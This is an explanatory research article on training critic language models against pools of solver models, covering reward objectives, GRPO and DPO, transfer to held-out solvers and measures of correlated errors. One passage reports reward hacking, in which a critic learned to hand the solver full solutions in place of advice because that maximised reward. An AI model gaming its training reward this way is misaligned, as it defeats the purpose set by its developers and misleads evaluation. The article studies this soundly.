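# Training critics against diverse pools of solver models

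## How a critic learns from a solver's second attempt

In research on language models, a critic is a model that learns to write feedback, called a critique, on another model's work. The other model, the solver, attempts a task, reads the critique and tries again, producing a revision. A critique has to contain something the solver can act on, whereas a verifier only marks an answer right or wrong, and a judge rates answers or picks the better of two.

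Researchers are interested in separate critics partly because models gain little from reviewing their own work. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a coding model critiqued its own solutions to competitive programming problems, and its success rate rose from 7.88% to 8.36%. Training a critic works better, but the simplest method uses only one solver, and the critic may then learn that solver's particular mistakes and habits. Some researchers therefore train one critic with a solver pool, a set of solvers that differ in size, developer or stage of training. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), for instance, a critic learned from four solvers and then faced a fifth, larger one. The fifth was a held-out solver, meaning one not used in training, so testing with it can show whether the critic's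 skill carries over.

### The training loop

One pass through the loop has five steps.

1. The solver reads a problem, x, and writes a first attempt, y₀.
2. The critic reads both and writes a critique, c.
3. The solver reads the problem, its own attempt and the critique, and writes a revision, y₁.
4. An outside check gives the revision a reward, R(y₁), often 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the critic's weights so that critiques that led to high rewards become more likely. The solver's weights stay fixed.

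Code is usually checked with a set of tests, and mathematics against an answer key. Where no single answer is right, a model has to do the scoring. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a separate reward model to grade news summaries before and after the critique.

Nobody grades the critique itself. In symbols, following Xie and colleagues with slightly changed letters, training tries to maximise

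J(θ) = E[R(y₁)], where y₀ ~ π(· | x), c ~ Q_θ(· | x, y₀), y₁ ~ π(· | x, y₀, c).

Here π is the solver, Q is the critic, θ is the critic's adjustable weights, and "~" means "sampled from". E is the average over problems and over the randomness in both models' outputs. The usual measure of success is the critique gain, E[R(y₁)] − E[R(y₀)]. The critic does not affect y₀, so maximising E[R(y₁)] also maximises the gain.

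In an example from Xie and colleagues, a solver must write a function that checks whether every odd index of a list holds an odd number. The solver's first attempt also required even numbers at even indices. For the list [1, 3, 5], counting from zero, the only odd index holds 3, so the function should return "true", but the attempt returns "false" because index 0 holds 1. The critic pointed out that the function tested the wrong condition and suggested checking only the numbers at odd indices. A revision that does so returns "true" for this list, and if it passes the remaining tests, the critique earns a reward of 1. A vaguer critique, such as "check your loop", might leave the solver with the same bug and earn 0. If a critique produces a correct revision six times in ten, its expected reward is 0.6.

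### The solver's two roles

The solver, π, appears twice in the objective because it produces both the attempt that the critic reviews and the revision that follows. If the solver often fails to handle empty inputs, much of the critic's practice will involve that error, and the critic can earn reward by routinely mentioning empty inputs without reading the code closely. The reward also depends on how the solver responds to critiques. Long instructions earn more reward when the solver needs every change spelled out, while brief critiques earn more when it drops correct answers at the first hint of doubt. A critic can therefore overfit to the solver's errors or to how it uses advice, and a new solver may differ in either respect.

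In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained critics for agents, which are solvers that work through many steps, such as searches. The critic comments partway through an attempt, so the "revision" is the rest of that attempt. In the main method, the comment came at a random step during training. In a variant, the solver chose when to ask for it. The variant did about as well on the training task but transferred less consistently to other solvers and tasks. Polezhaev and colleagues suggest this may be because one solver's choices exposed the critic to too narrow a range of situations.

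Useful advice also varied with the solver. On a web-search benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model tended to stop too early and did best with pointers on what to look up next. A 27-billion-parameter model tended to keep searching after it had enough, and did best when told to answer. The solvers decided for themselves when to ask for help, so this was not a controlled comparison. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in *How to Train Your Advisor* with advice about users' hidden preferences. A critic trained with GPT-4o mini did less well on two of three such tasks when it advised GPT-5, which they attributed to advice tailored to the first model. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) points out that a sound critique can still fail if the solver can't carry it out, so the same critique can help one solver much more than another.

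The most direct test of a mismatch between critic and solver keeps the solver's architecture and changes only its training. Polezhaev and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter solver further on a question-answering task until it stopped improving, at 49.69% success. The critic trained with the earlier version of the solver now added 2.00 points, while a new critic trained with the improved solver added 13.88. This gap is hard to explain unless the old critic had partly fitted to the earlier solver. When the solver had to search Wikipedia instead of a supplied set of passages, the old critic added more than the new one, 4.75 points against 3.69. But the new critic had never trained with Wikipedia search, so this comparison mixes a change of task with a change of solver.

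### Imitation, preferences and sampled groups

One of three common methods for training critics is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example critiques word by word. SFT teaches format well but is weak at teaching a critic to give useful advice. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter critic on about 10,000 examples and tested it on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems. The critic judged whether solutions were correct with 80.6% accuracy, compared with 51.8% for the solver judging itself. Yet the solver's success rate after revision rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critiques often located an error without suggesting a specific way to fix it.

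Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs. For the same problem and attempt, the trainer labels one critique c⁺ as preferred and another c⁻ as rejected, for example because c⁺ led to a better revision. The model then minimises

−log σ( β log[Q_θ(c⁺)/Q_ref(c⁺)] − β log[Q_θ(c⁻)/Q_ref(c⁻)] ),

where Q_ref is a frozen reference copy of the model, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely training holds to the reference. The loss falls as the critic makes c⁺ more likely, and c⁻ less likely, than the frozen copy does. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, presents it as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that the reference copy takes the place of an explicit penalty for drifting too far. Once the pairs exist, the solver no longer has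 to run.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is reinforcement learning, and it does need the solver throughout. The critic writes several critiques of the same attempt, the solver revises once for each, and the algorithm compares every reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the critic writes eight critiques of the odd-index function and two lead to working code. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Training makes the two successful critiques more likely, with an advantage of +1.73 each, and the other six less likely, with an advantage of −0.58 each. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from the group. Whether a problem is informative therefore depends on the solver as well as the critic.

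GRPO is attractive mainly because it needs no value function, the learned component that the older algorithm PPO uses to predict future reward, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Xie and colleagues tried PPO first and found its predictions of critique quality too unstable to use. GRPO's rewards are still noisy, because the same critique can lead to a good revision one time and a bad one the next. Tang and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over eight revisions per critique. Polezhaev and colleagues compared five continuations with one and saw similar final performance, so they kept to one.

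### What one solver's critic can do for another

The two best-documented baselines for a solver pool come from code and mathematics. The code baseline, Xie and colleagues' CTRL, used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model, both as the frozen solver and as the starting point for the critic. The model first wrote critiques with access to the test results, and supervised fine-tuning then taught it to write such critiques without them. The second stage trained the critic with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on 18,820 programming problems, with four first attempts per problem and eight critiques per group. Each critique had to contain an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, and the prompt forbade direct solutions. On CodeContests, a benchmark of competition problems, the fine-tuned critic helped the solver repair 3.52% of all solutions but caused it to break another 3.03%. After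 reinforcement learning, the solver repaired 4.73% and broke 0.85%.

Critique-RL used Qwen2.5-7B for both roles in its main 7B experiment. The solver was first fine-tuned on 21,973 worked solutions and 12,000 revisions so that it would follow critiques faithfully, and then frozen. In preliminary runs with a smaller model, Xi and colleagues tried rewarding the critic only for the solver's revision. When the reward was the revision's correctness, or its improvement over the first attempt, the critic became too conservative, and the solver kept more of its right answers but fixed few wrong ones. Weighting the reward towards fixing wrong answers made the critic too aggressive, and the solver spoiled more right answers. Neither critic became good at recognising both correct and incorrect attempts. Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. The first rewards only its verdict on whether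 the solver's first attempt is correct. The second adds a reward for a correct revision, while keeping some reward for the verdict and a penalty for drifting from the stage-one model.

Both groups then paired their critics with other solvers. The table compares CTRL's critic with the same coding model without critic training, and Critique-RL's critic with one that had only supervised fine-tuning. All gains are in percentage points after one round of written critique and revision.

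| Critic | Benchmark | Solver | Success without critic (%) | Gain, comparison critic | Gain, trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | CodeContests | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (training solver) | 7.88 | +0.48 | +3.88 |
| CTRL | CodeContests | GPT-4o | 20.61 | −0.37 | +2.42 |
| CTRL | LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (training solver) | 30.54 | +1.60 | +2.67 |
| CTRL | LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o | 32.32 | +3.04 | +1.07 |
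| CTRL | MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (training solver) | 77.83 | 0.00 | +1.01 |
| CTRL | MBPP+ | GPT-4o | 77.67 | −1.00 | +0.16 |
| Critique-RL | MATH | Qwen2.5-7B (training solver) | 45.74 | +6.10 | +12.66 |
| Critique-RL | MATH-500 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.60 | +1.00 | +2.00 |
| Critique-RL | MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 79.14 | +0.06 | +1.20 |
| Critique-RL | TheoremQA | Qwen2.5-7B (training solver) | 19.4 | +1.1 | +2.0 |
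| Critique-RL | TheoremQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.63 | +8.13 | +8.75 |
| Critique-RL | TheoremQA | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 21.38 | +0.25 | +2.13 |

A critic can help a solver it never trained with, including a much stronger one, but it is harder to say how much less effective its advice becomes. On CodeContests, GPT-4o gained less than the training solver, but it also started with far more correct solutions that it could break when revising. The critic's advice led GPT-4o to fix about 6% of its wrong solutions and break roughly 12% of its correct ones, compared with about 5% and 11% for the training solver. By these rates, the critic was almost as effective with GPT-4o as with the training solver.

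LiveCodeBench gives a cleaner comparison because the two solvers start at nearly the same level, but the result is less encouraging. Training raised the critic's value to its own solver from 1.60 to 2.67 points while cutting its value to GPT-4o from 3.04 to 1.07, as would be expected if the critic had overfit to its own solver. However, the percentages are consistent with a test set of only about 112 problems, so the drop for GPT-4o is about two problems.

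Critique-RL's mathematics gains fell from 12.66 points to 2.00 and 1.20 partly because stronger solvers leave fewer errors to fix. But the net gain also shrank as a share of the solver's errors, from about 23% for the training solver on MATH to 13% for the distilled reasoning model and 6% for the 72-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a smaller test set. The critic may have become specialized to the solver it trained with, or the errors that remain in a strong solver may be on problems too hard for a 7-billion-parameter critic.

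On TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions outside the training data, the reasoning model's gain was 8.75 points, compared with 8.13 for the critic that was only fine-tuned. Reinforcement learning roughly doubled the accuracy of the verdicts, from 24.38% to 51.13%, but added only 0.62 points to the revisions. Some of the gain may come simply from a second try, since the comparison doesn't include revision without a critique.

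The newest single-solver result is a stronger baseline for critics trained on diverse pools. Polezhaev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter critic with one frozen Qwen3-4B solver on questions that require combining several pieces of evidence. When the passages were supplied, the critic's advice during the attempt raised that solver's score by 25.31 points. It also added 13.19 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 9.31 for Qwen3.8-27B and 12.44 for Kimi K3, a far more capable model from another developer. With Wikipedia search, the gains were 10.75 points for the training solver, 0.81 for each of the other two Qwen models and 6.19 for Kimi K3. The two 0.81-point gains are well within the measurement uncertainty.

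A critic doesn't always help less when it advises a solver it wasn't trained with. On a tax-calculation task, the critic of Asawa and colleagues read a solver's first attempt and advised on a revision. Its advice raised GPT-4.1 mini, its training solver, from 64.8% to 76.8%, and GPT-5.2, which was held out of training, from 67.2% to 85.6%. The larger gain for GPT-5.2 is suggestive at best because the test had only 25 problems. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the same method gave even the training solver no significant gain. Tang and colleagues report that their critic also helps stronger solvers, but that result used only the critic's verdicts, to discard answers it judged wrong before a majority vote. No solver revised its answer.

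A critic can also earn a high reward by giving the solver the solution instead of criticising its attempt. When Polezhaev and colleagues tried their method on self-contained mathematics problems, within a few hundred training steps the critic began writing out solutions for the solver to copy. The objective permits this because, if the solver always copies, a correct solution earns the maximum reward. Such a critic could improve the results of any weaker solver that copies its solutions, so a gain on a held-out solver is convincing only if the critiques contain advice and not answers.

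Nobody trained a matching critic for GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so we can't measure how much performance the transferred critic lost. Each test also changed both the model that wrote the first attempt and the model that revised it. Separating the two effects would require giving one model's attempts to another model for revision. The range of solvers is also narrow. Critique-RL's training solver and both of its held-out solvers descend from Qwen models, so GPT-4o is the only solver in the table from outside that family. None of these studies trained a second critic on several solvers with the same training budget, so they don't show whether a pool of solvers produces a better critic than a single solver does.

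## How solvers differ and how diverse a pool really is

A second solver is worth adding to a critic's training only if it exposes the critic to something the first one doesn't. It may make different mistakes, write in a different style, or respond differently to the same advice. Solvers can differ in one of these ways but not another, so two models with recognisably different styles can still give the same wrong answers. Researchers have measured mistakes and style far more often than responses to advice, so most of the evidence concerns finished answers or verdicts on them, not critiques that a solver acts on.

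### Size, family, training stage and sampling

Larger solvers' mistakes tend to be harder to spot, mostly because larger models tend to be stronger. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then mark the solutions right or wrong. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. This comparison used only problems that every solver had failed at least once, so the gap doesn't arise simply because strong solvers fail on harder problems. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves, while strong ones might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, leaving fewer visible signs of error.

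A critic that practises only on weak solvers could therefore become good at finding contradictions and little else. Some researchers sort solvers into weak and strong groups for this reason. A solver's size may also change what advice it needs, as it seemed to in Polezhaev and colleagues' web-search test.

Models' writing styles differ more between developers than between sizes of the same model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how distinctive models were by training a classifier to identify which one had written a text. The classifier was right 59.8% of the time with four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%, and 97.1% of the time with chat models from five developers, where guessing would give 20%. Formatting explains little of this. For four small models from different families, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4% when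 the prompt asked for plain text without lists or bold type.

These differences in style matter when another model has to check the work. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. For a model trained on one solver's steps, another solver's steps may be unfamiliar even when the problem is not. Zhu and colleagues call this "step OOD" (out-of-distribution). In their example, five different numbers added in pairs give the sums 101 to 109 and 111, and the task is to find the largest number. GPT-4o analysed the sums and calculated, Qwen-72B solved equations, and Qwen-1.5B tried possibilities in a few steps and got the answer wrong. Checking a list of possibilities means looking for missing cases, while checking algebra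 means confirming that each equation follows from the last.

Their remedy is to show the scoring model similar questions and similar steps before it judges a new step. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, similar steps alone raised the average score from 59.9 to 63.0, and similar questions alone raised it to 65.0. Using both raised it to 65.8, so the steps added only 0.8 points once the model had the questions. But the questions came with worked solutions, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the effect of unfamiliar problems from that of unfamiliar steps. It also covers only scores, not written feedback.

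Model families differ much less in their mistakes than in their style. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, while random choices among the wrong options would have matched 12.7% of the time. In a second collection, of 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. Among the 349 models, a shared developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture by 7.6, so most of the agreement remained even between unrelated models.

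Solvers from the same family also don't necessarily use advice equally well. With Wikipedia search, Polezhaev and colleagues' critic helped Kimi K3 more than the larger Qwen models, though this may be because Kimi K3 is more capable.

Training stage can change style a great deal. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had only pretraining, from the instruction-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy. In a controlled comparison in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used GRPO to train three small open models as judges, and the average correlation between the judges' errors fell only from 0.174 to 0.153. Changing only the random seed added even less variety, with error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two Qwen judges, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

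How a solver uses advice can change a lot during training, which is why Polezhaev and colleagues' further-trained solver gained far more from a new critic than from the old one. Two checkpoints of the same solver can therefore be worth including in a pool even if they miss many of the same questions.

The easiest way to vary a pool is to prompt one model differently or sample from it at a higher temperature, which makes its word choice more random. This changes individual answers, but the model's typical mistakes tend to remain. AURORA, a framework for training models that score reasoning steps, uses a pool of both models and prompts.

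Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They measured errors in powers of ten. Across questions, errors correlated at 0.906 between two answers from the same model and at 0.591 between two answers from different models. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the typical spread of answers to a question, but it changed the error of a ten-answer average by about 1% at most, because the answers mostly scattered around the same wrong estimate.

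Prompts had a mixed effect. One rewording clearly improved accuracy, lowering the average error by 0.20 powers of ten, but two answers from one model still correlated at 0.913 when both used the new wording. Giving each member of a mixed team its own problem-solving template cut the team's error by 4.6%, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that, on one benchmark, judges with the same style of prompt shared no more errors than judges with different styles.

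Neither study tested written critiques. The nearest evidence is that copies of one model converged when they read one another's answers and revised, but their accuracy improved only slightly, about as much as when each revised alone. Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off reasoning mode in all their models, and repeated attempts by a reasoning model might differ more. Varied samples from one model can still give a critic practice with several versions of the same misconception, but they are a poor source of new misconceptions.

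### Labels that depend on the solver

An unfamiliar step changes only the input to Zhu and colleagues' scoring model, because whether the step is logically valid doesn't depend on who wrote it. Many process reward models are trained on a different kind of label, the chance that a particular solver will reach the right answer from a given point. To estimate it, the trainer stops a solution partway and has the solver finish it several times. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed, the label is 0.75. A weaker solver starting from the same text might succeed only 4 times, giving a label of 0.25 that is equally correct for that solver.

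Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate this effect from ordinary prediction error. Let c be the problem and the partial solution, r(c) the model's score, and q₁(c) and q₂(c) the chances that solvers 1 and 2 finish correctly. If the labels came from solver 1, the score's error for solver 2 is

r(c) − q₂(c) = [r(c) − q₁(c)] + [q₁(c) − q₂(c)].

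The first bracket is the score's error for solver 1. The second is the difference between the two solvers' chances of finishing correctly. The equation holds for any pair of solvers, because it only adds and subtracts q₁(c). In the example, a score of 0.75 is exactly right for solver 1 and 0.50 too high for solver 2. More labels from solver 1 can shrink the first bracket but cannot change the second.

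Qiao and colleagues checked for this on visual mathematics problems. They had a 2-billion-parameter solver continue each partial solution 16 times and compared its success rate with the scores of a model trained on existing labels. The scores were too high on average, and more so on a dataset outside the training data, where ordinary prediction error may also have contributed. To correct for this, they trained several scoring models and gave more weight to the lower scores. Lowering the scores makes sense when the solver is weaker than the one used to produce the labels, but a stronger solver would need them raised.

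Qiao and colleagues studied only numerical scores, but the same reasoning applies to a critic whose reward depends on the revision. Suppose a brief critique leads to a correct revision 90% of the time with one solver and 20% with another. Training on both gives that critique an average reward of 0.55, which matches neither solver's success rate. Training on a pool can keep the critic from assuming that one solver's response holds for all. But a critic that can't tell which solver it is advising has to compromise when solvers need different advice.

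### Measuring overlap in mistakes

The number of models or developers in a pool is a poor guide to its variety. It is better to give all the candidates the same questions and measure how far their mistakes overlap. Plain agreement is misleading here, because accurate models agree on the many questions that they both get right. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, an expected match of 82%. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

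k = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match).

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, k = (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, so they show half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Error consistency still treats two different wrong answers as a match. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, fix this with a measure called CAPA. It keeps the form of the equation but replaces the observed match with the average over questions of

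Σ p₁(o) p₂(o),

where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, and the sum runs over all the options. This is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew at random from its own probabilities. The expected match comes from two imaginary independent models that give the same average probability to the right answer and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show, and higher values mean more similar mistakes.

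Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two benchmarks of difficult questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Kim and colleagues also found more overlap among accurate models, even after allowing for shared developers and architectures.

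Some overlap in wrong answers may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. CAPA and the baseline from Kim and colleagues both treat wrong options as equally attractive, so neither can separate overlap caused by a tempting option from overlap caused by habits that two models acquired in similar training. Written solutions may show differences that multiple-choice answers don't, because two solvers can reach the same wrong option through different errors.

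Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain and colleagues had model judges choose the better of two responses and compared their errors. Recent frontier models from different developers, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The average between frontier models and small open models was only 0.07. Part of that drop comes from their different error rates, about 11% for the frontier models and 34% for the open ones, which limit the correlation to roughly 0.49 even if every frontier error is also an open-model error. But 0.07 is far below that limit, so combining strong and weak models probably adds more variety in mistakes than combining strong models from several developers.

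An average over pairs can also miss failures shared by the whole pool. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models in a pool failed on the same 3.0% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, whereas the average pairwise correlation would predict 0.5%. The paper warns that this simple calculation overstates the gap, but the gap remained with only one model per developer. It's therefore worth counting the questions that every candidate gets wrong as well as averaging over pairs.

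Researchers can also choose a pool without an answer key. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed the responses of 38 models to open-ended prompts. If two models' responses compress much better together than apart, the models share patterns in how they build text. After removing the effects of length and character frequencies, Tieman and Markou found that pairs with fewer shared patterns also gave fewer of the same wrong answers on ten other benchmarks. The relationship was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.216, but differences in the meaning of the responses had no comparable link to shared wrong answers.

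Tieman and Markou then used the Vendi score to pick groups of five models. The score measures variety as the effective number of distinct models in a group, here between 1 and 5. In a majority vote, the most varied groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Nobody has shown that the most varied groups would also train a better critic.

Mistakes that solvers share always hurt a vote, because the other models can't correct them, but they also mean that a critic's practice with one solver may already be useful for the next. High overlap therefore makes a large pool less valuable but also less necessary. None of these measures captures how solvers respond to advice. A researcher could compare that directly by giving several solvers the same attempts and critiques and seeing whether the same critiques help them all.

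### How many solvers a pool is worth

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate a critic's average critique gain over a broad population of solvers. She draws N solvers and collects M samples in total, divided equally among them. Each sample's gain can be written as

gain = overall average + solver effect + remaining variation.

The solver effect is the amount by which that solver's own average differs from the overall average, and its variance is B. The remaining variation comes from different problems and random outputs, and its variance is W. If the solvers and samples are independent, the variance of the estimated average gain is

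B/N + W/M.

Let B = 16, so that solvers typically differ from the overall average by 4 points, and let W = 1600, so that individual samples vary by 40 points. With M = 1000, using one solver gives a variance of 16 + 1.6 = 17.6, or a standard deviation of 4.2 points. With the same number of samples, using four solvers reduces the standard deviation to 2.4 points, and using sixteen reduces it to 1.6. Taking ten times as many samples from a single solver would only reduce it to 4.0, because the extra samples give no information about how other solvers would respond.

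Solvers from one family, or with similar training, may all differ from the wider population in the same direction. If their effects correlate at ρ, the pool behaves like a smaller number of independent solvers:

effective number = N / (1 + ρ(N − 1)).

At ρ = 0.5, sixteen solvers count as 16/8.5, or about 1.9. The effective number replaces N in B/N, while W/M stays the same.

| Solvers in the pool | Standard deviation if independent (points) | Effective number at ρ = 0.5 | Standard deviation at ρ = 0.5 (points) |
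|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| No limit | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

The effective number of solvers can never exceed 1/ρ, so adding more solvers of the same kind soon stops helping. Four solvers with independent effects give a better estimate here than any number of solvers whose effects correlate at 0.5.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the same formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with similarly correlated errors could not raise that count above about 2.6, and five judges already provided 1.96. Differences in question difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall against independent judges,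 or 13.5% when questions were grouped more finely by difficulty.

| Pool | Average error correlation | Number counted | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model sampled repeatedly (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.906 | 30 | 1.1 |
| Answers from different models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.591 | 30 | 1.7 |
| Judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.391 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Six frontier judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.44 | 6 | 1.9 |
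| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Six frontier and five small open judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 11 | 3.8 |

The rows can't be read as a ranking, because Fortuna and Bertalanič correlated the sizes of numerical errors, while the other two studies correlated right and wrong verdicts. These correlations also can't be used directly in the critique-gain calculation, which requires the correlation between solvers' average gains from advice. Two solvers that miss the same questions may still differ in how well they use a critique.

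A larger effective number also only lets a researcher measure the average gain more precisely. It does not guarantee that training on the pool will produce a good critic. The average gain could be zero, or a respectable average could hide losses for some solvers. A held-out solver unlike any in the pool could also respond in a way that the estimate of B did not capture.

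## Training one critic on several solvers

A varied pool is useful only if the critic learns from every solver in it. The training procedure is close to the single-solver loop, but it also needs a rule for how often each solver is used and a restriction on which rewards the algorithm may compare.

### The training loop with a pool

Let the pool contain N solvers, π₁ to π_N, with weights w₁ to w_N that add up to 1. One pass through the loop has seven steps.

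1. Draw solver i from the pool with probability wᵢ.
2. Draw a problem, x.
3. Solver i writes a first attempt, y₀.
4. The critic writes several critiques of that attempt.
5. Solver i revises the attempt separately under each critique.
6. An outside check scores each revision.
7. The algorithm compares the scores within this group and makes the critiques that led to better revisions more likely.

A training batch usually holds many such groups from different solvers, so one update to the critic can reflect the whole pool. The objective is a weighted sum of single-solver objectives:

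J(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ E[R(y₁)], where y₀ ~ πᵢ(· | x), c ~ Q_θ(· | x, y₀), y₁ ~ πᵢ(· | x, y₀, c).

The same critic, Q_θ, appears in every term, so a change that helps with one solver can hurt with another. As with one solver, maximising J also maximises the critique gain, which is now a weighted average over the pool.

The solver that wrote the attempt also has to revise it, because otherwise the critic's reward would depend on how well a different model follows advice about mistakes it might never have made. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, each of four Llama models revised only its own attempts. The reward was the share of revisions that a judge model preferred to the first attempt.

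### Comparing critiques within one solver

Suppose a strong solver's revisions succeed 80% of the time and a weak solver's 20% of the time, whatever the critic writes, so the critic has nothing to learn. If the two solvers appear equally often and the algorithm subtracts their shared average of 50% from each reward, critiques given to the strong solver still receive an average of +0.3 and critiques given to the weak one an average of −0.3.

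With unlimited samples, the shared average would do no harm. The probabilities of all possible critiques of one attempt add up to 1, so the critic can't make all of them more likely at once, and the undeserved rewards cancel. In practice, the critic writes only a few critiques per attempt, and training favours those few just because they were sampled. The shared average therefore adds noise, which can hide real differences. Suppose one critique raises the weak solver's success rate to 40% and another lowers it to 10%. Against a shared average of 50%, they earn −0.1 and −0.4, so a batch containing only the better critique will discourage it. Against their own average of 25%, they earn +0.15 and −0.15.

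Selecting critiques by a fixed standard is worse because more samples don't remove the error. In their preliminary experiments, Xi and colleagues prepared the critic by fine-tuning it on critiques that had led to correct revisions. This filter is sensible with one solver, but with the two solvers above, 80% of the selected examples would come from the strong solver, even though those critiques were no better.

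The remedy is to compare critiques only if they concern the same problem, the same attempt and the same solver. Problems differ in difficulty, and some attempts are much easier to fix than others. Xie and colleagues group critiques by problem and attempt, and *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), on critics for agents, groups them by question and original attempt. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* explains that such a group holds the prompt, the first response and the solver's ability constant. These methods train with one solver at a time, so every group automatically has a single solver. With a pool, the algorithm has to keep critiques for different solvers in separate groups.

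The four-Llama study achieved the same thing with a different formula. Let Uⱼ be the share of revisions under critique j that beat the first attempt. Training moves log[Q_θ(cⱼ)/Q_ref(cⱼ)] towards

Uⱼ/β − log Z,

where Q_ref is the critic before training and Z is the average of exp(Uⱼ/β) over the four critiques of that attempt. If a stronger solver raises all four values of U by 0.6, both terms rise by 0.6/β and the target stays the same. No critique gets credit for having gone to a good solver.

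One option Xi and colleagues tried, rewarding only the improvement over the first attempt, can't replace this grouping. All critiques in a group share the same first attempt, so subtracting its score doesn't change the differences between their rewards. Across groups, the subtraction corrects poorly for differences between solvers, because one right or wrong attempt is weak evidence of how often a solver succeeds after revision.

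### Solvers that always or never succeed

With GRPO, the critic learns nothing from groups in which all revisions succeed or all fail. Xie and colleagues consider this an advantage because it concentrates training on problems where the critique can make a difference. But with a pool of solvers, it also changes how much each solver influences the critic's training.

If each revision succeeds independently with probability p, a group of K revisions contains both successes and failures with probability

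1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ.

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so every mixed group (one whose rewards differ) has the same total squared advantage. A solver's effective weight is therefore roughly its chosen weight times the fraction of its groups that are mixed. With eight critiques per group, solvers with equal chosen weights can have very different effective weights.

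| Solver | Chosen weight | Success rate after revision | Mixed groups | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 33% | 2% | 15% | 10% |
| Middling | 33% | 50% | 99% | 67% |
| Strong | 33% | 95% | 34% | 23% |

The table assumes that a solver has the same chance of success on every problem. A solver that always succeeds on half the problems and never on the other half also averages 50%, but it gives the critic no signal. Mixed groups can also be uninformative. In the earlier example, where critiques had no effect, luck alone would make about 83% of groups mixed. Running several revisions per critique reduces the effect of luck, and the four-Llama study ran five.

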